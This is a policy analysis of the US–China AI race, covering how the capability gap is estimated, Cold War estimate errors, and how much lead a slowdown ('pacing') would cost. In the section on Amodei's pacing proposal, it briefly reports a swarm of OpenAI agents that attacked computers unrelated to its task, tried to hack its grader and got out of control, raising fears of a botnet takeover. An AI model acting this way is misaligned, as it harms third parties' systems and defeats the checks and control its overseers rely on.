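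The experiment gives weaker evidence that falling behind, by itself, makes people reckless. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when their lead was bigger. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness spreads between competitors than that a small gap causes it. Its setbacks also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit both countries.

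### What China wants

China published its AI plan in 2017, before Americans had estimates of the gap in months to cite, so such estimates are unlikely to have started the race. A more likely spur for the plan was AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind that had beaten the world's top-ranked Go player at a match in China two months earlier. The plan alarmed Americans even without such estimates. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the US was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", according to Transformer.

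The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the next turn to 2021 and 2022. American policymakers, who had worried about misuse of advanced AI in general, began to worry about China in particular, especially if it reached AGI first. They decided to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down. This also happened before CAISI existed. In the early years, declared ambitions and guesses about the future played the role that published estimates play in the loop.

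The loop also requires China to respond in kind. But when Chinese companies caught up in 2024, their government responded mainly by promoting the use of AI. According to The Wire China, Beijing "doubled down" on adoption after Zhipu and DeepSeek released strong models that year. Its AI Plus programme mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This suggests that the agency sees AI as a technology to spread across the economy, not as an immediately decisive weapon.

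The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

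The available evidence suggests that Chinese leaders are competing mainly over the use of AI, while the heads of several Chinese companies want AGI. An American crash programme to beat China to AGI would therefore probably be racing those companies more than the Chinese state. But public plans can't rule out a secret programme, and a government that wants AI in every factory may still push its companies to match the best American models. China could also feel threatened by the American goal without sharing it, and a crash programme could change its leaders' priorities. Werner argues that if they came to believe that losing would mean permanent subjugation, their logical choices would be to catch up or to stop everyone's progress, for instance by disrupting the production of advanced chips.

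### American reactions to R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both suddenly made the American lead look smaller, so they are a good test of how Americans react. After R1, Meta studied DeepSeek's methods. David Sacks cited R1 only to defend a decision Trump had already made, so his reaction only partly fits a loop in which acting on the gap makes both countries develop AI faster.

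The loop's claim that fear lowers caution has better support, because senior officials have openly argued against slowing down for safety. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused to work on safety, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of its systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI doesn't do what people want. Arbel and Tokson quote both men.

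In May 2026, this reasoning affected a decision about an executive order on AI. Under the draft, companies would have voluntarily given the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump called off the signing ceremony on the day it was planned. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binkley's Associated Press report, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

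Twelve days later Trump signed an order that capped the review at 30 days, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Concern about the lead may have shortened the review, but it didn't prevent one. There may also have been other reasons for the delay. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a Semafor report that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had pushed for the postponement. All three have money in AI companies that a slower release could hurt.

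Trump's explanation is also the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, which is that a leader who knows it is well ahead can take more safety precautions. CAISI had estimated that same month that the US led DeepSeek by eight months, yet Trump used the lead as a reason for less caution. If officials want speed whether the lead is short or long, a longer lead won't make them more careful.

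When K3 came out in July 2026, Sacks again argued against regulation. But by mid-September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety reasons, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump rejected the idea, and Garekar attributes the rejection to Trump's view of AI leadership as a contest with China. Trump's allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

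The companies asked for a coordinated slowdown because none of them wants to slow down alone, as one would expect of competitors in a race. But a strong Chinese model didn't stop them from wanting to slow down. In this case, fear of China influenced the White House more than the companies.

### American companies race each other

In a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He writes that neither is meaningfully regulated and that only money and physics limit them. If the race among companies sets the pace of AI development, American policy towards China would change that pace only a little.

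The safety formula supports this view because the leader's safety depends on the team in second place, and an American laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American laboratory. Suppose OpenAI is 0.05 ahead of an American rival and 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese company, with an enmity of 1 between all the teams. OpenAI's safety is then 0.05. Doubling its lead over the Chinese company to 0.8 would not change its safety, because OpenAI would still have to hurry to stay ahead of the American rival.

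The gap with China could still matter if American companies mind losing to each other much less than China minds losing to them. If the American rival's enmity were only 0.1, it would allow a safety level of 0.5, while the Chinese company would allow only 0.4, so China would be the reason to hurry. Executives who say they could tolerate losing to a domestic competitor but not to China are therefore making a claim about enmity, which determines whether the gap affects their behaviour at all.

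The behaviour of US labs suggests that domestic competition matters a great deal. OpenAI's US rivals were already trying to match its o1 model when experts commonly thought China was years behind, and Arbel and Tokson note that labs now swap places on the leaderboards every month.

Companies may also have reasons to race that are unrelated to foreign policy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Government subsidies justified by the gap could therefore speed up the race between companies, even if China never responded.

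*Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of competing firms, adds that a severe danger won't stop a race unless the danger grows as the technology advances. Firms that already face a high risk of catastrophe have little left to lose, so a slightly higher risk barely deters them. Similarly, officials who expect defeat by China to be catastrophic might accept a large risk from their own country's AI because losing looks just as bad.

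Competition between American companies probably explains the pace of American AI development better than the gap with China does. The gap has had more effect on how the government responds to that pace. It gives officials who already favour speed a reason to leave the companies alone, and it makes a domestic agreement to slow down look as if it would help China. If China were not part of the debate, American companies would still be racing, but the government would find it easier to restrain them.

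### Would it help to stop talking about the gap?

Defenders of the race framing reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. China's armed forces buy commercial AI, both governments want to lead, and Moonshot would try to take Anthropic's customers even if no official called it a race. Most critics accept this. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, and Werner believes AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage. But they reject the idea of a contest with a finish line and a single winner.

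That idea can make a real rivalry more dangerous. In the models, states take more risks when enmity is higher and when a small lead matters more to the outcome. Politicians can't change how decisive AI really is, but they can change how decisive their own officials and their rivals believe it is. Telling everyone that the winner will dominate the world and the loser will be enslaved pushes both groups to believe AI is more decisive, which encourages them to take more risks. Changing the language wouldn't end the rivalry, but it might reduce the risks each side is willing to take.

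Racing isn't always in a country's self-interest, even when it has a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Losing control of a superintelligence would harm both the country that built it and its rival, so self-interest could lead both to accept a moratorium. This result depends on the assumed risk and on how much each country expects to gain by winning, so it won't persuade an official who thinks the risk is tiny.

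Another reply is that if nobody discussed the gap, people would rely on rumours about it. Sam Altman's claim in 2017 that China had an AGI "Manhattan Project" could impress intelligence officials partly because nobody had good figures to check it against. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US built missiles rapidly during the Cold War because it believed false Soviet boasts about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. But they also describe a case where secrecy helped. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were.

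That kind of secrecy is mostly no longer possible for AI. Anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, and companies announce their scores on the day of release. Total ignorance may be the safest condition in the theoretical models, but CAISI can't restore it by withholding its estimates. Other estimates would still circulate, without a careful one from CAISI among them.

Careful estimates can also reduce alarm. Werner used one in her own argument against racing. She wrote that alarm about China might make sense if Beijing were going all out while Washington lagged behind, then cited benchmarks that put China about a year behind. If CAISI had published nothing about V4 Pro in May 2026, officials would have had only DeepSeek's own claim of a three-to-six-month lag, which is more alarming than CAISI's estimate of eight months.

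## What happened when the US acted on earlier estimates of a rival's strength?

In several cases where the US acted on estimates of a rival's strength, the true figures later came out. In the 1950s Washington twice believed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was overtaking it in nuclear weapons. In the 1960s it underestimated Soviet nuclear strength. In the 1980s it launched an AI programme partly because of an announcement from Japan. Much of the evidence on the Soviet cases comes from CIA publications, which may be biased in the agency's favour, but their writers could compare the secret estimates with what the Soviet Union built.

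### The bomber gap

At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. The Bison was a new jet that seemed able to reach North America. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and since some of any fleet is always under repair, analysts assumed there might be 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

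American analysts now expected mass production, and they overestimated the number of Soviet heavy bombers until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and focused mainly on missiles. Supporters of air power had wanted more American bombers since at least 1948, but according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), their campaign "went into high gear" after the show. The Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons and asked for extra B-52s to catch up.

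In the summer of 1956, the CIA's new U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers. Because of these pictures, the White House refused the Air Force's request, but it couldn't tell Congress why because the U-2 was secret. When the CIA lowered its figures that November, some members of Congress suspected that someone had either inflated the old figures to get money for the Air Force or cut the new ones to hold down spending.

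The photographs stopped an increase in the bomber programme, but the US still ended up with almost 750 B-52s, several times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union had.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the US. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later a panel chaired by Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959, and recommended many more missiles and a huge programme of fallout shelters. Eisenhower resisted much of the spending, but the Soviet successes still led the US to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

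In February 1960 the intelligence agencies agreed on a forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers, though the Air Force dissented from the later figures. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA study (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compared the forecast with the number that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
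| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

US intelligence agencies had good evidence about Soviet missile tests. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959 but learned of only 25, and rightly concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. But the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. Soviet leaders had instead decided to build a few launchers and wait for a better missile, because the SS-6 was cumbersome and couldn't hold its fuel for long.

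The CIA looked for other signs of a large missile force. Roland Inlow, who led a team of its missile analysts, used American experience to estimate that the Soviet Union would need a large number of factories and up to 500,000 construction workers to deploy 500 missiles on the forecast schedule. Nobody had seen activity on that scale. A review of about 95 suspected launch sites in the spring of 1960 confirmed only the test range. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. The U-2 had photographed too little of the country to disprove this claim, and the flights ended that May when the Soviets shot one of the planes down.

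Each service's estimate also suited its budget interests. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. A large Soviet force was an argument for buying more bombers and missiles, mostly for the Air Force, while a small one left more money for the other services. The Army and Navy came closest, but even their figure was more than double the number of launchers the Soviet Union had.

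Satellites settled the question. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the secret Corona programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the US and Britain, reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. In September 1961 a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented again, expecting about 250, but the forecast was right.

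By then the US was ahead in ICBMs, and may have been since 1959. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with giving the government a sounder basis for its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. The build-up still continued, and by 1967 the US had 1,054 ICBMs. The Air Force had wanted considerably more, so the correction may have prevented a larger force, but it didn't bring the American force down to near the Soviet level.

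The American build-up probably enlarged the Soviet missile programme, but it didn't start it. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) judged that Soviet leaders considered themselves inferior and knew that more American missiles were coming. Over the next decade, the Soviet Union built a larger ICBM force than the American one, and the timing is consistent with the security dilemma. In CIA's *Watching the Bear*, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff argues that American assessments, through the policies based on them, influenced the threat they were supposed to measure. However, the Soviet Union was already developing its second generation of missiles around 1958, and American analysts thought in 1961 that it wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable.

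### Wohlstetter and the opposite error

After the missile gap, many people in Washington believed that the US always overestimated Soviet strength. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), using 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that US defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971. Most gave a range. The low end was never too high, the midpoint was too high only twice, and the high end reached the true number only nine times.

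| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Average middle forecast as a share of the actual number | Forecast increase as a share of the actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | – |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | – |

The last column excludes launchers the Soviet Union had already built or begun when the secretary made the forecast. For ICBMs, the actual increase was three times the forecast. By then, satellites had made launchers much easier to count. When analysts estimated how many of the ICBM launchers already started would be complete by a given date, they were only 3% too low on average. They measured the Soviet force very well but still failed to predict how fast it would grow.

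Wohlstetter blamed these underestimates on the memory of the missile gap and on a theory about deterrence. Many American strategists thought about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly that many ICBMs, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara saw no sign that it wanted a force as large as the American one. Between October 1966 and October 1967, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720. McNamara wrongly predicted a slowdown in his next annual statement.

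All 51 forecasts describe the same build-up, so a single wrong belief about Soviet aims could explain nearly all the errors. Wohlstetter also began his count in 1962, just after the largest overestimates. The New York Review of Books objected that over 20 years the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the official "worst case", but the 51 forecasts contradict that for launcher numbers in the 1960s. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* supports a middle position, reporting that analysts underestimated later Soviet ICBM deployments by about as many launchers as they had overestimated them in the previous decade, though the later error was a much smaller percentage of the force. Wohlstetter himself thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly.

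Wohlstetter's articles strengthened the case for more accurate American missiles and weakened the case for détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered that competing for a nuclear lead made no sense whichever side was ahead, so he did not need to dispute Wohlstetter's figures. He compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill and proposed that the US suspend many of its new weapons programmes to see whether the Soviet Union would respond in kind. His grandson recounts the exchange in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019).

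Estimates then rose again. In 1976 the government let outside critics, known as Team B, check the CIA's work. In an extract in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B says it focused on what the Soviet Union was striving for and did not assess its chances of success. Satellites could not have corrected an estimate of that kind. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly as many as the US's 2,200 and was adding around 500 a year. At that rate it would have had about 7,000 by then, half the highest projection.

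### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1981 Japan announced plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. American computer scientists warned that Japan might overtake the US in computing as it had in consumer electronics. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, published its own plan for machine intelligence, *Strategic Computing*. The plan focused on military problems, but the Japanese project helped the plan's supporters make their case in Washington.

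In 1983 the US could only compare its plans with Japan's, because Japan had barely begun to build its machines and nobody could test them. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed something more tangible than a foreign threat to sell the programme, so he promised specific products. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing research, thought it almost pointless to make such promises, because nobody could know what the research would produce.

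The programme lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion on top of DARPA's usual computing budget, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). It paid for work on chips, supercomputers, driverless vehicles and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of that book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. The military did not get the thinking machines in the plan, but the research on chips and parallel computing would have been worth doing even without a Japanese rival.

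Japan's project also fell short, ending in the early 1990s without commercial success. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that its researchers had a machine with 64 processors working in parallel, after first announcing 1,000. They were also publishing their results, and an American computer scientist told the newspaper that they were "completely open to us". By the late 1980s, officials in Washington could have found out how far Japan had got, but DARPA's programme continued for several more years.

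### Counting missiles and testing models

The AI gap differs from the missile gap in ways that make it both harder and easier to measure. Soviet launchers were large and stayed in one place, so analysts could count them once Corona satellites had photographed enough of the country. Analysts also broadly knew what a launcher could do. Satellites can find a large data centre, but photographs don't show what a model can do. Evaluators have to infer that from tests, and the answer depends on which tests they choose.

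On the other hand, CAISI can download an open-weight model and test it 1,000 times, which no American laboratory could do with a Soviet SS-6 missile. It can therefore check a Chinese company's claims within weeks, as it did with Z.ai's coding claims for GLM-5.2. The US needed about two and a half years to disprove Khrushchev's claim in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs.

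Testing published models can't rule out that China has a stronger secret one. Bird and Bird say the hardest task in the missile gap was proving that the Soviet Union had no large hidden force, which only photographs of every likely site could do. For AI, estimates of China's chips and electricity would be a better check, much as Inlow asked where the half a million construction workers such a force would have needed were.

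The choice of what to count mattered for missiles too. The US overestimated Soviet ICBMs while underestimating the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, and Wohlstetter calculated that by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. Americans saw a missile gap because they counted the missiles that could reach America. An AI index that gives little weight to hacking could mislead in the same way.

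US forecasts of Soviet forces in the 1960s are the closest parallel to today's estimates. Analysts knew the size of the existing Soviet force to within a few percent, yet they predicted only a third of its further growth in ICBMs. Even if CAISI measured China's lag perfectly, a forecast of when China will catch up could still be very inaccurate, because the date depends on what Chinese leaders and companies decide to do.

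### When better measurement calmed policy

The bomber gap is the clearest case of better measurement restraining US policy. The Air Force based its case for extra B-52s on a specific estimate of the number of Soviet bombers, the photographs arrived before the government had agreed to buy the planes, and the president trusted the photographs. Corrections had less effect when any of these conditions was missing.

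By the time the missile estimate was corrected in September 1961, the American programmes already had contractors, budgets and supporters in Congress, and the government had reasons unrelated to the Soviet count for wanting a large force. DARPA's computing programme didn't depend on Japan's success either, once Cooper had promised the armed forces their own machines. More accurate figures reduce alarm only when the earlier ones were too high, and Wohlstetter's correction raised the estimate, which strengthened the case for new weapons.

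A correction can also backfire if it looks political. In January 1960, officials said the missile gap had disappeared, explaining that they now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed", as Parkinson and Potter recount. The new method was better, but it also suited an administration that wanted to limit spending. CAISI invites the same suspicion when it changes its tests between estimates, as it did in 2026. It could respond by also scoring each new model on the old tests for a while and publishing both results. Eisenhower couldn't show Congress his U-2 photographs, but CAISI can publish most of its evidence, and doubters can download the Chinese model and repeat the public tests.

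## How much of its lead could the US give up by slowing down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up, which he calls pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

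He wants companies to keep training models but let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, then to agree on limits within democratic countries, and eventually to involve China. If China doesn't take part, he argues in a passage that Qian quotes, the US can slow down by no more than its lead before Chinese projects pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would widen it with limits on chips and chipmaking tools, better protection against theft, and action against distillation.

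Amodei expressed the same view of China in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, calling it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down. He also has a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of other AI companies at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that bound every company could help the leader stay in front. But pacing would also delay Anthropic's own products, and readers can check the argument about the lead without trusting him.

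### How much delay a lead buys

Suppose the US leads by seven months and China keeps improving as fast as the US has until now. The US could stop for seven months, go at half speed for 14, or go at three-quarters speed for 28 before China caught up. Each option delays American models by seven months. Amodei hopes that pacing will give the US "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Under the limit he sets, the US can't get that much time on its own unless it first gains something like the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants by 2028.

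The published gap would also be slow to reflect how much of its lead the US was losing in a slowdown. This table assumes that the US drops to half speed and China continues as before.

| Months since the US slowed down | Published gap (months) | Months until China reaches the best US model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 |

For the first seven months, Chinese models reach levels that American models reached before the slowdown, so the backward-looking gap doesn't change. By the time it starts to fall, the US has lost half its lead. Officials who wanted to end the slowdown in time would have to rely on the forward-looking gap, even though it is only a forecast.

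### "Get ahead first"

Several people in Washington told Qian that the US should use stricter export controls and anti-distillation measures to get further ahead, and would then feel more comfortable about pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She worries that without a number, "get ahead first" can be an excuse to put off regulation forever. David Sacks's record gives her worry some support, since he opposed regulation both when he thought the lead was three months and when he thought it was nine.

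This objection applies less to Amodei because he wants to start slowing down now. But a lead "as large as possible" is as open-ended as Jake Sullivan's aim for chips in 2022. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the US has to lead in, by how much and for how long.

Someone who wanted to answer Qian could set the number in advance:

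lead needed = delay wanted + safety margin − delay the same policy causes in China

If the US wanted six months for safety work and a margin of two months, and its slowdown delayed China by three months, it would need a five-month lead, which it already has. If it wanted a year for safety work with the same margin, and China didn't slow down, it would need a 14-month lead.

Qian thinks no number will reassure people who expect some other advantage to speed China up. She reviews several such claims, including three about AI inputs: talent, electricity and data.

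On talent, Qian cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. However, all 100 researchers had already left China, so their choices are weak evidence about graduates who never leave. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more and more of them stay there. Talent may well help China over a decade, but Qian's narrower claim that it would change little during a slowdown still looks right.

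China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. Qian discounts this advantage because China has less electricity per person and industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Those points are weak, because a data centre needs spare power in one place and China is adding capacity quickly. Her better argument is that electricity can't replace missing chips. Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but China is short of advanced chips and memory of any kind.

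Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance system and huge internet companies give it more data to train on. She says that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that apps such as WeChat keep outside crawlers away, so laboratories in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress also depends increasingly on post-training, which comes after a model has learned from general text and needs specialised data. She cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Camera footage and chat logs are hard to turn into the exercises that post-training requires, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of these exercises.

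### Why China might slow down too

Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed if the US slowed down. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis questions this assumption and concludes that the US could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. Based on Epoch's seven-month gap and IFP's estimate of distillation, it estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US.

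Distillation and the other ways Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones work only while the American ones are ahead. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies could reach roughly the same level by copying them, but would need their own chips and ideas to go further.

If American companies stopped improving their models altogether, an option Amodei rejects, China could come close to the best American model after about seven months. To pass it without help, China would need about 13 months, the gap between its own resources and America's. So if the fear is that China will pull ahead, the limit on a slowdown is closer to 13 months than to seven.

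On the same figures, ending all distillation and other copying would lengthen the US lead from seven months to 13, but China would still take about 13 months to overtake the US, with or without copying. Stopping distillation is still worthwhile because it would keep dangerous abilities out of Chinese models for longer, but that is a weaker reason to postpone pacing until the lead has grown.

This reasoning assumes that China's own speed is steady, but nobody has been able to observe that speed while China has had American models to learn from. *America First*, a Substack article, also finds it plausible that if American companies coordinated their pace, this would slow the development of open models in the rest of the world, but it calls this speculation.

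According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories have copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. American companies now hide their models' reasoning, but copiers can still see each action a model takes and run its code to check whether it works. ChinaTalk also says that China is closest to the US in this field, but CAISI's tests suggest otherwise, since GLM-5.2 was furthest behind on long software tasks. The evidence for heavy copying is better, since MiniMax's campaign, the largest that Anthropic disclosed in February, focused on agentic coding. If ChinaTalk is right about the copying, Chinese laboratories would be set back most by a lack of new American coding models, which can help to build the next generation of models.

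### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The first is for the government or the companies to limit what goes into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to do AI research. The second is to limit the growth of capability. One advantage of limiting compute is that officials can count chips. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that a limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce because nobody can measure the frontier itself.

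According to IFP's figures, each halving of US compute would shorten the US lead by 3.25 months. The table also shows the effect of smaller and larger cuts.

| Cut in US compute | Months lost | Left of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 0.5 |

If the US halved its compute, its advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and it would still be nearly four months ahead. Even a cut of three-quarters would leave the two countries about level. ChinaTalk likewise expects such limits to erase much of the lead, but probably not all of it.

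The table is only a rough guide. IFP's August figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth 4.5 months, so halving compute would cut that report's eight-month lead to 3.5 months. The table also assumes that distillation always gains China 6.5 months. If Chinese laboratories always recover half of the lead that compute gives the US, as IFP's figures suggest they do now, halving American compute would reduce the lead from 6.5 months to about 4.9, which is half the loss in the table.

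If the US halved its compute and then let it grow at the old rate, it would lose the 3.25 months only once. If it instead held its compute constant, it would lose 3.25 months every time China's compute doubled, so a seven-month lead would be gone after a little over two doublings.

The result would also depend on which work the companies gave up. A company that had to halve its compute might serve fewer customers rather than cut its research. That would protect the lead but would not improve safety. ChinaTalk expects American companies that slow down to lose money, although their lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

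There is so far only one small example of a limit on automated research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. This is one of the voluntary steps by Anthropic that Amodei (2026) listed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei also suggested a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

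Häggström, who had already argued that companies should stop altogether, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, and six waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, since Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. The US lead over China can't explain why the wait is so short, because a seven-month lead would cover 15 such waits even if all research stopped during each one. Competition with OpenAI is a more likely explanation.

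### Holding models back

ChinaTalk's other scenario is a longer wait between finishing a model and releasing it. ChinaTalk estimates that the US is about seven months ahead in public releases, but that its true lead, measured by when models are finished, is about nine months.

Suppose American companies waited six more months before releasing each model. If Chinese laboratories did not depend on American models at all, their release dates would not change. The gap between releases would shrink from seven months to one, while the true lead stayed at nine months. If Chinese laboratories could advance only by following American releases, their models would also arrive six months later. The gap between releases would then stay at seven months, and the true lead would grow to 15. China is somewhere between these extremes, so ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps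 widen it.

Published estimates would be misleading in the meantime. If China depended on American models for about half of its progress, the gap between releases would fall from seven months to four, and headlines would report that China was catching up, even though the true US lead had risen from nine months to 12.

Delaying a release therefore gives up little of the lead, but it does less for safety. It gives testers more time before the public gets a model, but it doesn't slow the growth of capability, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. OpenAI's swarm got out of control inside the company, so a later release date wouldn't have prevented that.

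### Theft, secrecy, chips and automated research

Longer release delays make theft more rewarding. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, and a company that delays a release by six months has to guard the weights for that much longer. If China stole them in the first week, the US would have almost no real lead, regardless of the release dates. Delaying a release may therefore require better security than American companies have.

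Distillation could also continue despite the companies' new defences. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese resellers called "transfer stations" provide access to Claude through foreign servers, and that some sell their users' questions and answers as training data. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on those reconstructions improved greatly.

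A secret Chinese lead would be harder to deal with. ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese companies rush their models out, which makes a large hidden lead unlikely for now. But if the US slowed down, a Chinese lab about to overtake it would have a good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement might end the slowdown.

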